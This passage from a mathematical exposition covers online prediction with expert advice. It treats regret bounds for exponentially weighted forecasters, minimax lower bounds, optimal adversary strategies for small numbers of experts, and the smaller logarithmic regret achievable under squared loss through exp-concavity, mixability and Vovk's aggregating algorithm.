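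Their constant is half of 1.307, a number that also arises in the study of Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. The optimal rule depends only on the round t and the difference between the two experts' cumulative losses. When this difference exceeds about 1.307√t, the rule gives the trailing expert no weight, which never happens with exponential weights. Even if the regret in the early rounds is ignored, an opponent can still force a regret of nearly 0.653√t later.

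The guarantee is weaker when T is unknown because the opponent in effect chooses when to stop. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, study games that instead end at random, with the same small probability after every round, so that neither side knows when play will stop. They show that, in the limit of long games, the best guarantee is no worse than the average of the known-T guarantees over the random horizon. For up to five experts the two are equal, so not knowing T makes no difference to the guarantee on average.

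As the number of experts k grows, the relative increase in regret from not knowing T shrinks to zero, even if an opponent chooses when to stop. In 2020, Harvey and colleagues conjectured that the best anytime regret approaches the known-T value, √((t/2) ln k), for large k. Harvey, Liaw and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice*, supported this with a continuous-time method that achieves the equivalent rate when the experts' results are independent Brownian motions. At that time, the best known anytime bound for general k was still √(t ln k). Calder and Drenska report an algorithm by Cai and colleagues that needs no horizon and has a regret of at most √((t/2) ln k) × (1 + ε) at every t, where ε is of the order of √((ln ln k)/(ln k)).

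This ε shrinks very slowly. Ignoring its unknown constant factor, it is 0.60 for ten experts and still 0.44 for a million, while the falling rate's excess is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. The result therefore settles the limit of many experts, but it doesn't show that the new algorithm has the better guarantee for the numbers of experts that forecasters usually combine. Harvey and colleagues note that √(t ln k) is the best anytime bound for exponential weights with rates of the form c/√t, so changing c cannot close the gap.

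## Can any method beat the square-root bound?

So far we have upper bounds on the regret of particular methods. To find out whether another method could do much better, we need a lower bound that applies to every method.

### Minimax regret

For a given loss, number of experts k and horizon T, a forecasting method's worst case is the largest regret it can have over all expert forecasts and outcomes. The minimax regret R(k,T) is the smallest worst case that any method achieves. Any one method's worst case is therefore an upper bound on R(k,T), and the exponentially weighted forecaster gives R(k,T) ≤ √((T/2) ln k) for every convex loss in [0,1]. Proving a lower bound requires showing that every method has large regret on some sequence of expert forecasts and outcomes.

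For the absolute loss |p − y| on yes/no events, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a way to calculate R(k,T) exactly. The opponent's best play is to split the experts in each round into those who forecast 1 and those who forecast 0, and then toss a fair coin for the outcome. Let the vector M hold the experts' losses so far, and let v(M,r) be the average final loss of the best expert when r rounds remain and the opponent chooses the splits that make this loss smallest. Then v(M,0) is the smallest entry of M, and

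v(M,r) = the smallest value, over all vectors Z of zeros and ones, of ½ v(M + Z, r − 1) + ½ v(M + 1 − Z, r − 1).

Here Z lists the experts' forecasts, which are also their losses if the outcome is 0, and 1 − Z lists their losses if it is 1. The forecaster loses T/2 on average against coin flips, so R(k,T) = T/2 − v(0,T). The optimal forecast is

p = ½ [1 + v(M + Z, r − 1) − v(M + 1 − Z, r − 1)],

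which leaves the forecaster equally well off whether or not it rains. With three experts and four rounds, R is 17/16 = 1.0625, while the square-root bound is 1.48. The calculation grows exponentially with k, however, and the recursion gives no formula for large T.

### A lower bound from coin flips

A simpler opponent is enough to show how R(k,T) grows. Suppose a fair coin decides every outcome, and each expert also tosses a coin in every round to choose between 0 and 1. If the forecaster announces p, its absolute loss is p or 1 − p with equal probability, so its expected loss is 1/2. Every method therefore has an expected total loss of T/2, even if the forecaster sees all the experts' forecasts in advance.

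Each expert also expects to lose T/2, but the experts' totals differ by luck. An expert's loss is the number of wrong guesses in T fair tosses, which has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2. By the central limit theorem, for large T the loss of expert i is close to T/2 − (√T/2) G(i), where G(1), …, G(k) are independent standard normal variables. The best expert is the luckiest one, so

expected regret ≈ (√T/2) × E[max of G(1), …, G(k)].

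The expected maximum is about √(2 ln k) for large k. Multiplying this by √T/2 gives √((T/2) ln k), which is the upper bound.

This is an average over random sequences, while minimax regret concerns the worst sequence. A method's regret on its worst sequence is at least its average regret. Since every method has the same average here, every method has a sequence on which its regret is at least that large.

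### The largest of k normal variables

One half of the claim about the maximum, that it is at most √(2 ln k), has a short proof. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

exp(λ E[max]) ≤ E[exp(λ max)] ≤ E[exp(λG(1))] + … + E[exp(λG(k))] = k exp(λ²/2),

because the exponential of the maximum is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λ/2, and λ = √(2 ln k) makes the right-hand side √(2 ln k). This is the same trade-off as in the choice of the learning rate.

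The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x is roughly exp(−x²/2), apart from a factor that matters much less when x is large. Among k such variables, about k exp(−x²/2) exceed x. This number is large when x is somewhat below √(2 ln k) and small when x is somewhat above it, so the maximum is usually close to √(2 ln k), though the approximation improves slowly as k grows.

| Experts k | Expected maximum | √(2 ln k) | Ratio |
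|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 0.93 |

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest expert's loss is about 24.3 below 500 on average, whereas the upper bound on the regret is 33.9. The ratio of minimax regret to the bound tends to 1 if T goes to infinity first, which makes the normal approximation accurate, and k then does the same. The bound is not sharp when k is huge compared with T. A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 has an absolute loss of exactly T/2, so its regret is at most T/2, which is below the bound of √((T/2) ln k) whenever T < 2 ln k.

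### Which losses the result covers

The general theorem gives one bound for all convex losses with values in [0,1]. The absolute loss belongs to this class, so no bound for the whole class can have a constant smaller than 1/√2 in front of √(T ln k) or grow more slowly in T or k. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi reach the same conclusion for Hedge.

Some losses in the class still allow much smaller regret. The coin-flip argument fails under squared loss because always predicting 0.5 loses 0.25 per round, while an expert who guesses 0 or 1 loses 0.5 on average. The best achievable regret under squared loss does not grow with T. Logarithmic loss is unbounded, so it lies outside the class, but its minimax regret is exactly ln k once T is at least log₂ k.

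For any loss, the minimax regret must depend on k unless it is already zero with two experts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show this with k = 2^m experts and m stages of T rounds each. They number the experts in binary and let each expert's forecasts in stage s depend only on the s-th digit of its number. The forecaster then sees only two different forecasts in any round, so in each stage the opponent can force a regret of R(2,T), the minimax regret for two experts over T rounds, towards one of the two digits. One expert has that digit in every stage, and the regret towards that expert is at least m × R(2,T). Since m = log₂ k, the minimax regret over all mT rounds is at least log₂ k × R(2,T).

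### Exponential weights reach their own bound

The coin-flip argument becomes sharp only with many experts, but the bound for exponential weights is already sharp with two. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) proved this in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, using an adversary that divides an even number of experts into two equal groups. The groups alternate in losing 1 for most of the game. In the last T^(3/4) rounds, one expert loses nothing and all the others lose 1.

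Hedge incurs regret of about ηT/8 in the first phase and about (ln k)/η in the second. These are the two terms of the upper bound, so for large T no fixed learning rate has a worst-case regret noticeably below √((T/2) ln k). Regret can also come close to the bound over short horizons. With two experts, 1,000 rounds and the tuned rate of 0.0745, alternating which expert does better for 940 rounds and then favouring one for 60 gives a regret of 18.1, against a bound of 18.6. The forecaster under absolute loss has the same regret on yes/no events, where its loss equals Hedge's.

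For odd k, the teams can't be equal in size, and the lower bound is multiplied by √(1 − 1/k²), which is 0.94 for three experts and 0.98 for five. Both results hold for fixed rates and for rates that fall over time. Gravin and colleagues also showed that if the rate varies arbitrarily with the round, or the forecaster draws it at random, the worst-case regret is still at least two thirds of √((T/2) ln k) for even k. Before this work, the best lower bound for exponential weights with a fixed rate was (1/4)√(T log₂ k), which is 2.35 times smaller than the upper bound.

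### Optimal play with two experts

Thomas Cover solved the two-expert game in 1965. In each round, the opponent tosses a fair coin to decide which expert loses 1, and the other loses 0. Every method then loses T/2 on average, so its average regret is half the average final gap between the experts. The gap is the distance of a random walk with steps of ±1 from its starting point, which averages about √(2T/π) for large T. Half of this is √(T/(2π)) ≈ 0.399√T, the known-T optimum given earlier. Experts with independent fair-coin losses would give only about 0.282√T, because the gap doesn't change when their losses are equal, which happens in about half the rounds.

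Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, showed that the forecaster's best reply gives each expert a weight equal to the probability that this expert will finish in the lead if coin flips decide the remaining rounds. If an expert leads by 10, this probability is about 0.63 with 900 rounds left, 0.84 with 100 left and over 0.999 with 10 left. Exponential weights tuned for 1,000 rounds give the leader 0.68 in all three cases. They do worse because they ignore how much time remains for the lead to change, and no exponential weighting rule or mixture of such rules is optimal.

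### Three, four and five experts

With more experts, the opponent has to decide which of them should lose together. Gravin and colleagues simplified this choice by proving that the opponent can keep all the experts' expected losses equal in every round and still force as much regret. All methods then have the same expected loss, and the regret is the experts' average loss minus the best expert's loss. While one expert leads alone, both losses rise by the same expected amount, so the expected regret increases only in rounds that begin with a tie for the lead. The opponent should therefore make the leading experts tie as often as possible.

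In the comb strategy, the adversary ranks the experts from lowest to highest cumulative loss and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked experts lose 1. The top two experts have different losses in every round, so the gap between them always changes. Gravin and colleagues proved that comb is optimal for three experts in long games that stop at random, and they conjectured that it is optimal in the limit of long games for any number of experts. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang later solved the four-expert game, where comb is again optimal.

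The conjecture is false for five experts. *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy* (2019) compared comb, which groups ranks 1, 3 and 5 against 2 and 4, with a strategy that groups ranks 1 and 3 against 2, 4 and 5. The second strategy did better in the paper's computations for games of fixed length. In September 2026, Calder and Drenska proved the conjecture false in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* by deriving an explicit solution for these games. Grouping ranks 1 and 3 is optimal at every point of the game, while comb is optimal only when the first two experts are tied and the third and fourth are also tied. The proof builds on their solution for random stopping in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (2026). *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (2026) solves the random-stopping game independently.

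### Fixed length and random stopping

A game that stops with probability δ after each round has an average length of 1/δ. For long games, the table gives the optimal regret in both versions as a multiple of √T, where T is the fixed or average length. The last column shows how far the square-root bound is above the optimum for fixed-length games.

| Experts | Optimum, random stopping | Optimum, fixed length | √((ln k)/2) | Bound above fixed-length optimum |
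|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.399 | 0.589 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.532 | 0.741 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.555 | 0.627 | 0.833 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.613 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 30% |

For two and four experts, the last column is also the excess regret of exponential weights, because the method reaches its bound when the number of experts k is even. Its excess is between 31% and 39% for three experts and between 27% and 30% for five. With two experts over 1,000 rounds, its worst-case regret is about 18.6, compared with 12.6 for the optimal method.

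The fixed-length values are 2/√π ≈ 1.128 times the random-stopping values, because √T is smaller on average when the length is random. Calder and Drenska show that the ratio tends to 2/√π as k grows, but whether it equals 2/√π exactly for any k above five is open.

Exponential weights do much better when the game stops with a fixed probability δ after each round. The expected time remaining is then always the same, so a rule that doesn't depend on the round number loses little. With two experts, the optimal weight on the one trailing by d is about ½ exp(−√(2δ) d), which is close to the exponential weight 1/(1 + exp(ηd)). Gravin and colleagues found that the best fixed η has a worst-case regret of 0.391/√δ, 11% above the optimum of 0.354/√δ.

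For larger k, a modified coin-flip opponent limits how much another method could improve on exponential weights. In each round, a random half of the experts is right, instead of each expert guessing independently. One expert being right then makes each of the others less likely to be right, which raises the random-expert lower bound by a factor of √(k/(k − 1)). For ten experts in a long game of fixed length, the minimax regret is therefore at least 0.811√T, so the regret of exponential weights is at most 32% above the minimax. The limit is 20% for a hundred experts and 15% for a thousand.

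### Six or more experts

A rank-ordered strategy splits the experts' ranks into two fixed groups and uses a coin toss in each round to decide which group loses. In October 2026, Calder and Drenska proved that no such strategy is optimal throughout the game for six or more experts, whether the game's length is fixed or random.

Their proof rules out the candidate splits in three steps. First, when all experts outside the top five are far behind, those experts have almost no chance of finishing first, so the game is nearly a five-expert game. An optimal split must therefore divide the first five ranks as the only optimal five-expert split does, with 1 and 3 against 2, 4 and 5. Second, when one expert is far ahead of everyone else, an optimal split can put at most one other expert in the leader's group. This leaves only ranks 1 and 3 against all the rest. Third, that split cannot be optimal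 when three experts share the lead and the others are tied with one another behind them, because this would contradict the equation that the optimal regret satisfies.

The result also rules out drawing a split at random with fixed probabilities each round and, in games of fixed length, choosing it by the number of rounds left. The opponent's best split must depend on how far apart the experts are, and nobody has yet described it for six or more experts. Still, Kobzar, Kohn and Wang showed that in long games of fixed length Comb does at least as well as a fully random opponent for any number of experts, so the regret it forces also approaches √((T/2) ln k) as k grows.

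## Does squared loss allow a smaller regret?

Yes. Under squared loss, for every T, the exponentially weighted forecaster can keep its regret to at most 2 ln k, and one that combines the experts by a different formula can keep it to at most (1/2) ln k. With ten experts, these limits are about 4.6 and 1.2.

### The variance that the Hedge proof leaves out

Under squared loss, the loss of an average forecast is lower than the experts' average loss by exactly the weighted variance of the forecasts. If expert i has share q(i) of the total weight and p is the weighted average forecast, this variance is

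v = q(1)(f(1) − p)² + … + q(k)(f(k) − p)².

Machine-learning researchers call this identity the ambiguity decomposition. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which studies combinations of AI forecasters, credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) uses the weighted form to analyse how much an ensemble's error changes when one model is left out.

The proof of the square-root bound drops v, which is never negative, and bounds the mixability gap (the difference between Hedge's loss and the mix loss) by η/8 per round. If we keep v, the regret is at most (ln k)/η plus the sum over all rounds of (gap − v). If v is at least as large as the gap in every round, the regret is at most (ln k)/η.

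A second-order estimate shows when this happens. For small η, the gap is about η/2 times the variance of the experts' losses. An expert's loss differs from the loss of p by

(f(i) − y)² − (p − y)² = (f(i) − p) × (f(i) + p − 2y).

The last factor lies between −2 and 2 because f(i), p and y all lie in [0,1], so the squared difference is at most 4(f(i) − p)² and its weighted average is at most 4v. The variance of the losses is no larger than their mean squared distance from any fixed number, such as the loss of p, so it is also at most 4v. The gap is then at most about (η/2) × 4v = 2ηv, which is no more than v when η ≤ 1/2.

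The gap is closest to v when the experts are confident, similar and wrong. If two equally weighted experts predict 0.9 and 1 and it stays dry, the gap at η = 1/2 is 0.0023 and v is 0.0025.

### Exp-concavity and the 2 ln k bound

The estimate ignores higher-order terms, but a short exact argument gives the same threshold. Fix the outcome y and consider F(p) = exp(−η(p − y)²) as a function of the forecast. Its first derivative is −2η(p − y)F(p), and its second derivative is

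F″(p) = 2η (2η(p − y)² − 1) F(p).

The second derivative of F is zero or negative exactly when (p − y)² ≤ 1/(2η). Since (p − y)² can be as large as 1, F is concave on [0,1] for every y if and only if η ≤ 1/2. A loss for which F is concave for every y is called exp-concave for that η.

Now apply Jensen's inequality to F instead of to the loss. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average, so

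W(t)/W(t−1) = q(1) F(f(1,t)) + … + q(k) F(f(k,t)) ≤ F(p(t)) = exp(−η × the forecaster's loss in round t).

Unlike the corresponding step in the Hedge proof, this one has no error term. Consider the potential

S(t) = exp(ηL(t)) × W(t) = exp(η(L(t) − L(1,t))) + … + exp(η(L(t) − L(k,t))).

In round t the first factor grows by exp(η × loss) and W shrinks by at least as much, so S never rises. It starts at k. Each of its k terms is positive, so none can exceed k, and taking the logarithm of the best expert's term gives

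L(t) − L* ≤ (ln k)/η for every t.

The largest rate the argument permits, η = 1/2, gives a regret of at most 2 ln k. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the result in this form for any exp-concave loss. Their theorem doesn't require the loss to be bounded, so it also covers logarithmic loss, which is exp-concave for η = 1.

Koehler (2026) derives the same forecaster from Bayes' rule in the lecture notes *The Learning from Experts Problem*. Suppose that one expert is right, that each expert is equally likely at first to be that one, and that each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² centred on the right expert's forecast. The posterior probability of expert i is then proportional to exp(−η L(i,t)) with η = 1/(2σ²), and the forecaster predicts the posterior mean. The rate 1/2 corresponds to σ = 1, a very wide distribution for an outcome between 0 and 1. The guarantee doesn't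 depend on this model being true.

Unequal starting weights are also simpler to handle here than under the square-root bound. The regret against an expert that starts with share q of the weight is at most 2 ln(1/q), and the best learning rate is 1/2 whatever q is. For example, if one of ten experts starts with half the weight and the others split the rest equally, the regret is at most 1.4 against that expert and 5.8 against each of the others.

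### Comparing the bounds

The new bound is smaller than √((T/2) ln k) when T > 8 ln k, which means T ≥ 19 for ten experts. The table compares both bounds for ten experts with the T/4 guarantee of always predicting 0.5.

| Rounds | Always 0.5 | Square-root bound | Weighted average, η = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 25 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 33.9 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 107.3 | 4.6 |

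At T = 8 ln k all three bounds are equal. For shorter horizons, always predicting 0.5 has the best guarantee, and for longer ones, Hedge with learning rate 1/2 does. So under squared loss the square-root bound is never smaller than both of the others. Liu and Ding (2026) use this choice in *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries*, where a forecaster who knows T picks one of the two methods before the first round and has regret of at most the smaller of T/4 and 2 ln k.

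Their application also shows why a bound with ln k and no T is useful. A system has to state the probability that a passage of a document contains the answer to a question, before a checker reveals whether it does. Liu and Ding treat every possible position of the answer as an expert that predicts 1 for passages that include that position and 0 for the rest. If the candidate passages have at most m different starting points and m different end points, there are at most m² + 1 experts with different forecasts. With m = 90, that is about 8,100 experts, and the regret is at most 18. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) describes a similar method for decisions with d numerical components, which places an expert at every point of a fine grid. The logarithm of the number of experts is then of the order of d ln T, but the number itself can be exponential in d, which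 makes the method slow.

### What happens at the rate tuned for Hedge

Many forecasters who follow a textbook will use η = √(8 ln k / T) even for squared loss. Once this rate is at most 1/2, which requires T ≥ 32 ln k, or 74 rounds with ten experts, the exp-concavity argument applies and the regret is at most

(ln k)/η = √((T/8) ln k).

This is half the square-root bound, because the term ηT/8 is gone. The new bound still grows with √T. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds it is 17.0, compared with 4.6 at η = 1/2.

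With the tuned rate, the regret itself can grow with T, not just the bound. Suppose it never rains, one expert always says 0 and nine always say 1. The best expert has zero loss, so the regret is the forecaster's whole loss. With η = 1/2 this is 3.2 for any large T. With the tuned rate it is 10.7 over 1,000 rounds and 33.1 over 10,000, because the rate falls as T grows and the nine bad experts keep their influence for longer. A low rate normally guards against short-lived leads, but under squared loss the gain from averaging makes up for the loss from reacting to them, as long as η is at most 1/2.

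### Why averaging cannot use a higher rate

A higher rate would make (ln k)/η smaller, but the bound can fail when η is above 1/2, as a small example shows. Suppose it stays dry every day. On odd days the first expert says 1 and the second says 1 − ε, and on even days they swap. Over two days each expert loses 1 + (1 − ε)².

On odd days the two weights are equal and the forecast is 1 − ε/2. On even days the expert who did slightly better the day before has slightly more weight, and this is the expert who now says 1. The forecaster has moved towards the wrong one. Expanding in powers of ε, the forecaster's loss over the two days exceeds each expert's by

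(η − 1/2) ε² + terms of order ε³.

For any η above 1/2, a small enough ε makes this excess positive. It recurs every two days, so the regret grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.2, the regret after 1,000 rounds is 6.2 for η = 1 and 21.7 for η = 2, both well above 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4. With η = 1/2, the forecaster's total loss is slightly lower than either expert's.

Confident forecasts that turn out wrong limit the learning rate η, because F is concave only where (p − y)² ≤ 1/(2η). If the experts always stay between 0.3 and 0.7 on yes/no events, no squared error exceeds 0.49 and η can rise to 1.02. The regret of the weighted average is then at most 0.98 ln k, or about 2.3 with ten experts.

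### Mixability and the aggregating algorithm

The exp-concavity proof needs only one thing from the forecast p(t): that its loss is at most the mix loss of the round. The forecaster doesn't know the outcome yet, but can compute what the mix loss would be for each possible outcome y:

g(y) = −(1/η) ln [q(1) exp(−η(f(1) − y)²) + … + q(k) exp(−η(f(k) − y)²)].

If in each round some forecast p satisfies (p − y)² ≤ g(y) for every possible y, the forecaster can announce it, and the total loss is at most the total mix loss, which is at most L* + (ln k)/η. A loss is mixable for η if such a p exists for all weights and all expert forecasts. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) explains that exp-concavity is the special case in which the weighted average itself satisfies the inequality. Vovk's aggregating algorithm can use any p that satisfies it, so it can use a higher rate.

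For yes/no events the condition has two parts, p² ≤ g(0) and (1 − p)² ≤ g(1). To see when both can hold, plot for every forecast f between 0 and 1 the point with coordinates

x = exp(−ηf²) and z = exp(−η(1 − f)²).

A larger x means a smaller loss if it stays dry, and a larger z means a smaller loss if it rains. As f goes from 0 to 1, the point (x, z) traces a curve. Each expert's forecast gives a point on this curve, and the weighted average of these points is a point A with coordinates exp(−ηg(0)) and exp(−ηg(1)). If the curve is concave, A lies on or below it, so the point on the curve with the same x as A has at least as large a z. The forecast at that point satisfies both conditions.

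The slope of the curve is −((1 − f)/f) × exp(η(2f − 1)). Since x falls as f rises, the curve is concave if the size of the slope falls as f rises. The derivative of the logarithm of that size is 2η − 1/(f(1 − f)), which is negative or zero when

η ≤ 1/(2f(1 − f)).

The right-hand side is smallest at f = 1/2, where it equals 2. So squared loss is mixable for every η up to 2, four times the limit for averaging.

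It remains to pick p. A simple choice makes the margin equal for both outcomes, p² − g(0) = (1 − p)² − g(1). Solving for p gives

p = (1 + g(0) − g(1))/2.

This forecast always satisfies both conditions when η ≤ 2, and it always lies in [0,1]. V'yugin and Trunov (2019), in *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, state the same formula in a slightly different form. It is also what Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call the greedy forecast, because it minimises the largest possible rise of the potential. With η = 2 the regret is at most

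(1/2) ln k for every T,

or 1.15 with ten experts.

In round 1 of the three-expert example, the experts forecast 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 with equal weights. With η = 2, g(0) is 0.276 and g(1) is 0.238, so the combined forecast is (1 + 0.276 − 0.238)/2 = 0.519. Any forecast between 0.512 and 0.525 would satisfy both conditions. The plain average, 0.533, would lose 0.284 if it stayed dry, which exceeds g(0).

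The aggregating forecast depends on how far apart the experts' forecasts are as well as on their average. If every expert says 0.9, then g(0) = 0.81 and g(1) = 0.01, and only p = 0.9 works. If 90% of the weight is on experts who say 1 and 10% on experts who say 0, the average is again 0.9, but p has to lie between 0.787 and 0.868, and the formula gives 0.854. No function of the average alone works in both cases. Averaging puts the forecast too close to 1 in the second case, where a dry day would greatly increase the weight of the experts who said 0.

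The new bound is nearly tight on the sequence with one right expert and nine wrong ones, where the aggregating forecaster's regret is 1.06 and the limit is 1.15. The weighted average with η = 2 has a regret of 1.13 on this sequence, so nearly all of the improvement over 3.2 comes from the higher rate. The aggregating forecaster's formula keeps the regret within the bound at that rate, but the weighted average can exceed it. When the two experts take turns predicting 1 and 0.8 in dry weather, the weighted average with η = 2 has a regret of 21.7 after 1,000 rounds, while the aggregating forecaster's total loss is 6.2 lower than either expert's.

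A forecaster with a smaller regret bound can still have a larger loss on a particular sequence. Over the four days of the three-expert example, the aggregating forecaster has a loss of 1.057 and a regret of 0.217, against a bound of 0.549. The weighted average with η = 1/2 has a loss of 0.963 and a regret of 0.123, although its bound is 2.2.

The result also holds when outcomes can be any number in [0,1], as Haussler and colleagues showed. The reason is short. The condition (p − y)² ≤ g(y) is equivalent to

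q(1) exp(−η[(f(1) − y)² − (p − y)²]) + … + q(k) exp(−η[(f(k) − y)² − (p − y)²]) ≤ 1.

The y² terms in each square bracket cancel, leaving a linear function of y. The left-hand side is therefore a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is convex in y. A convex function that is at most 1 at y = 0 and y = 1 is at most 1 everywhere between them, so a forecast that satisfies the inequality for both yes/no outcomes also satisfies it for every fractional outcome.

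The more complicated formula lowers the regret constant for some losses but not others. In Warmuth's table of regret constants, squared loss has a constant of 2 with averaging and 1/2 with the more complicated formula, while logarithmic loss has a constant of 1 with both. Under logarithmic loss, the weighted average is the only forecast that satisfies the condition at η = 1.

### The matching lower bound

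No method can improve on the constant 1/2. The proof uses coin flips, as the lower bound for absolute loss does, but the experts have to be much more cautious. Let a fair coin decide every outcome, and let each expert toss its own coin in each round to say either 1/2 + h or 1/2 − h. No forecaster can expect to lose less than 1/4 per round. An expert loses

1/4 + h² − h if it leans the right way, and 1/4 + h² + h if it leans the wrong way.

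On average an expert therefore loses h² more per round than a forecaster who says 0.5. But its total loss has a standard deviation of h√T, and the luckiest of k experts is about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below the mean when k is large. The expected regret of any forecaster is then at least about

h√(2T ln k) − h²T.

A larger h increases both the effect of luck (the first term) and the loss from overconfidence (the second). The opponent's best choice is h = √((ln k)/(2T)), which makes the expression equal to (1/2) ln k. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, h is 0.034, so the experts predict 0.466 or 0.534. Under absolute loss, overconfidence doesn't raise the expected loss on a coin flip, so the opponent can let the experts predict 0 or 1, and the regret grows with √T.

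Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, prove such a result for a wide class of losses. Each loss has a constant c, which is 1/2 for squared loss, and every method has a worst-case regret of at least (c − o(1)) ln k, where o(1) tends to zero as k and T both grow. In their proof, the experts' forecasts are slightly to either side of the best possible forecast, as above, and the probability of rain is the one that makes the regret largest. For squared loss that probability is 1/2, which is also where the limit on η in the mixability proof binds.

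For small k the approximation √(2 ln k) is poor. The luckiest of ten experts is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the coin-flip argument gives a regret of about 0.59 instead of 1.15. Chris Watkins found a way to raise this bound to 1.15, and Vovk and Zhdanov give the proof. Suppose that some method kept the regret against ten experts below a constant a for every T, with a < (1/2) ln 10. A forecaster with 100 experts could then split them into ten groups of ten, run the method within each group, and run it again on the ten resulting forecasts. Its regret against any of the 100 experts would be at most 2a. With m layers, the regret against 10^m experts would be at most ma, which is a/(ln 10) times the logarithm of the number of experts. Since a/(ln 10) is below 1/2, this contradicts the lower bound of Haussler and colleagues once m is large enough. So for every number of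 experts, (1/2) ln k is the smallest constant that any method can guarantee at all horizons. Over a short horizon the minimax regret can be lower, as the T/4 guarantee shows.

### The Brier score with several outcomes

A football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, so a forecast is a list of three probabilities. Its loss is the summed Brier score. Vovk and Zhdanov found the aggregating algorithm for this loss with any number of outcomes. They use the rate η = 1, and each round goes as follows.

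1. For each possible outcome o, compute G(o) = −ln of the sum, over the experts, of weight × exp(−loss), where the loss is the one the expert would have if o happened.
2. Find the number s for which the positive parts of s − G(o), added over all outcomes, make 2.
3. Give outcome o the probability (s − G(o))/2, or zero if this is negative.
4. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−loss).

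Suppose two experts, each with weight 1/2, forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Then G is 0.557, 0.819 and 0.726 for the three outcomes, s is 1.367, and the algorithm forecasts (0.405, 0.274, 0.321). The average of the two experts' forecasts is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Both experts gave the second outcome 0.3, but the algorithm gives it 0.274 because they disagree about the other two.

The regret is at most ln k for every T and any number of outcomes, and Vovk and Zhdanov prove that no method can guarantee a smaller constant. Their proof generalises the concave curve to a surface with one dimension fewer than the number of outcomes. This surface first loses the required curvature as η passes 1, near the point where two outcomes have probability 1/2 each and all the others have zero, so the hardest case effectively has only two outcomes.

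With two outcomes, the result is the same as the one for yes/no events, up to the scale of the loss. V'yugin and Trunov state that if a loss is mixable for η, then c times the loss is mixable for η/c. The score summed over both outcomes is twice the one-term score, so the learning rate halves and the regret doubles.

| Method | One-term score | Summed score, two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | η = 1/2, regret at most 2 ln k | η = 1/4, regret at most 4 ln k |
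| Aggregating algorithm | η = 2, regret at most (1/2) ln k | η = 1, regret at most ln k |

For ten experts the aggregating bound is therefore 1.15 on one scale and 2.30 on the other.

The bound of 4 ln k for averaging also holds with more than two outcomes. The second-derivative argument works in any direction when the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome is at most 1/(2η). For probability vectors that distance is at most 2, so η can be 1/4. Vovk and Zhdanov quote a slightly weaker bound, (16/3) ln k for three outcomes, because they start from a general result about forecasts inside a ball.

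### Other ranges and whole distributions

For forecasts and outcomes in an interval [a, b], squared loss is mixable for learning rates η up to 2/(b − a)² (*Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice*, 2023), which gives a regret bound of ((b − a)²/2) ln k for k experts. If the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, the limit on η is 1/(2(b − a)²) (*Mixability of Integral Losses*, 2019), and the bound is 2(b − a)² ln k. For ten experts and temperatures within a 20-degree range, these bounds are 461 and 1,842 squared degrees in total, compared with about 13,600 for the square-root bound over 1,000 rounds.

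The forecaster has to know the range in advance, and a single extreme outcome can make that range very wide. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) studies outcomes that have a finite average square but occasionally take huge values. The bound for the weighted average is 2 ln k times the expected largest squared error, which can be very large even though it does not contain T explicitly. The paper proposes an algorithm whose regret in its example is on the order of (4 + Y²) ln(kT), where Y is the largest size of any expert's forecast. This regret grows only logarithmically with T.

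The squared-loss result also extends to experts who forecast a whole distribution. For example, an expert might forecast tomorrow's electricity demand by giving the probability F(u) that demand is at most u, for every u between a and b. The continuous ranked probability score treats F(u) as a forecast of the yes/no event "demand is at most u" and integrates its squared error over all u. V'yugin and Trunov prove that this score is mixable for η = 2/(b − a), so the regret is at most ((b − a)/2) ln k. Their forecaster applies the formula for p with η = 2 separately at each threshold u, using the same weights for all thresholds.

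### When the square-root bound is the right tool

Squared loss allows much smaller regret than the square-root bound, but textbooks still teach that bound because it holds under weaker assumptions. The loss only has to be convex with a bounded range, and when there are no forecasts to average, it only has to be bounded. The square-root bound therefore also covers many useful losses that have no curvature to exploit.

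Absolute loss is the standard example of a loss that is not mixable for any η. If two experts with equal weight forecast 0 and 1, the mix loss is −(1/η) ln((1 + e^(−η))/2) for either outcome, which is below 1/2 for every η > 0. But a forecast p has loss p if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, and one of these is at least 1/2. So no forecast has a loss at or below the mix loss for both outcomes. Orabona gives this proof for outcomes of −1 and 1.

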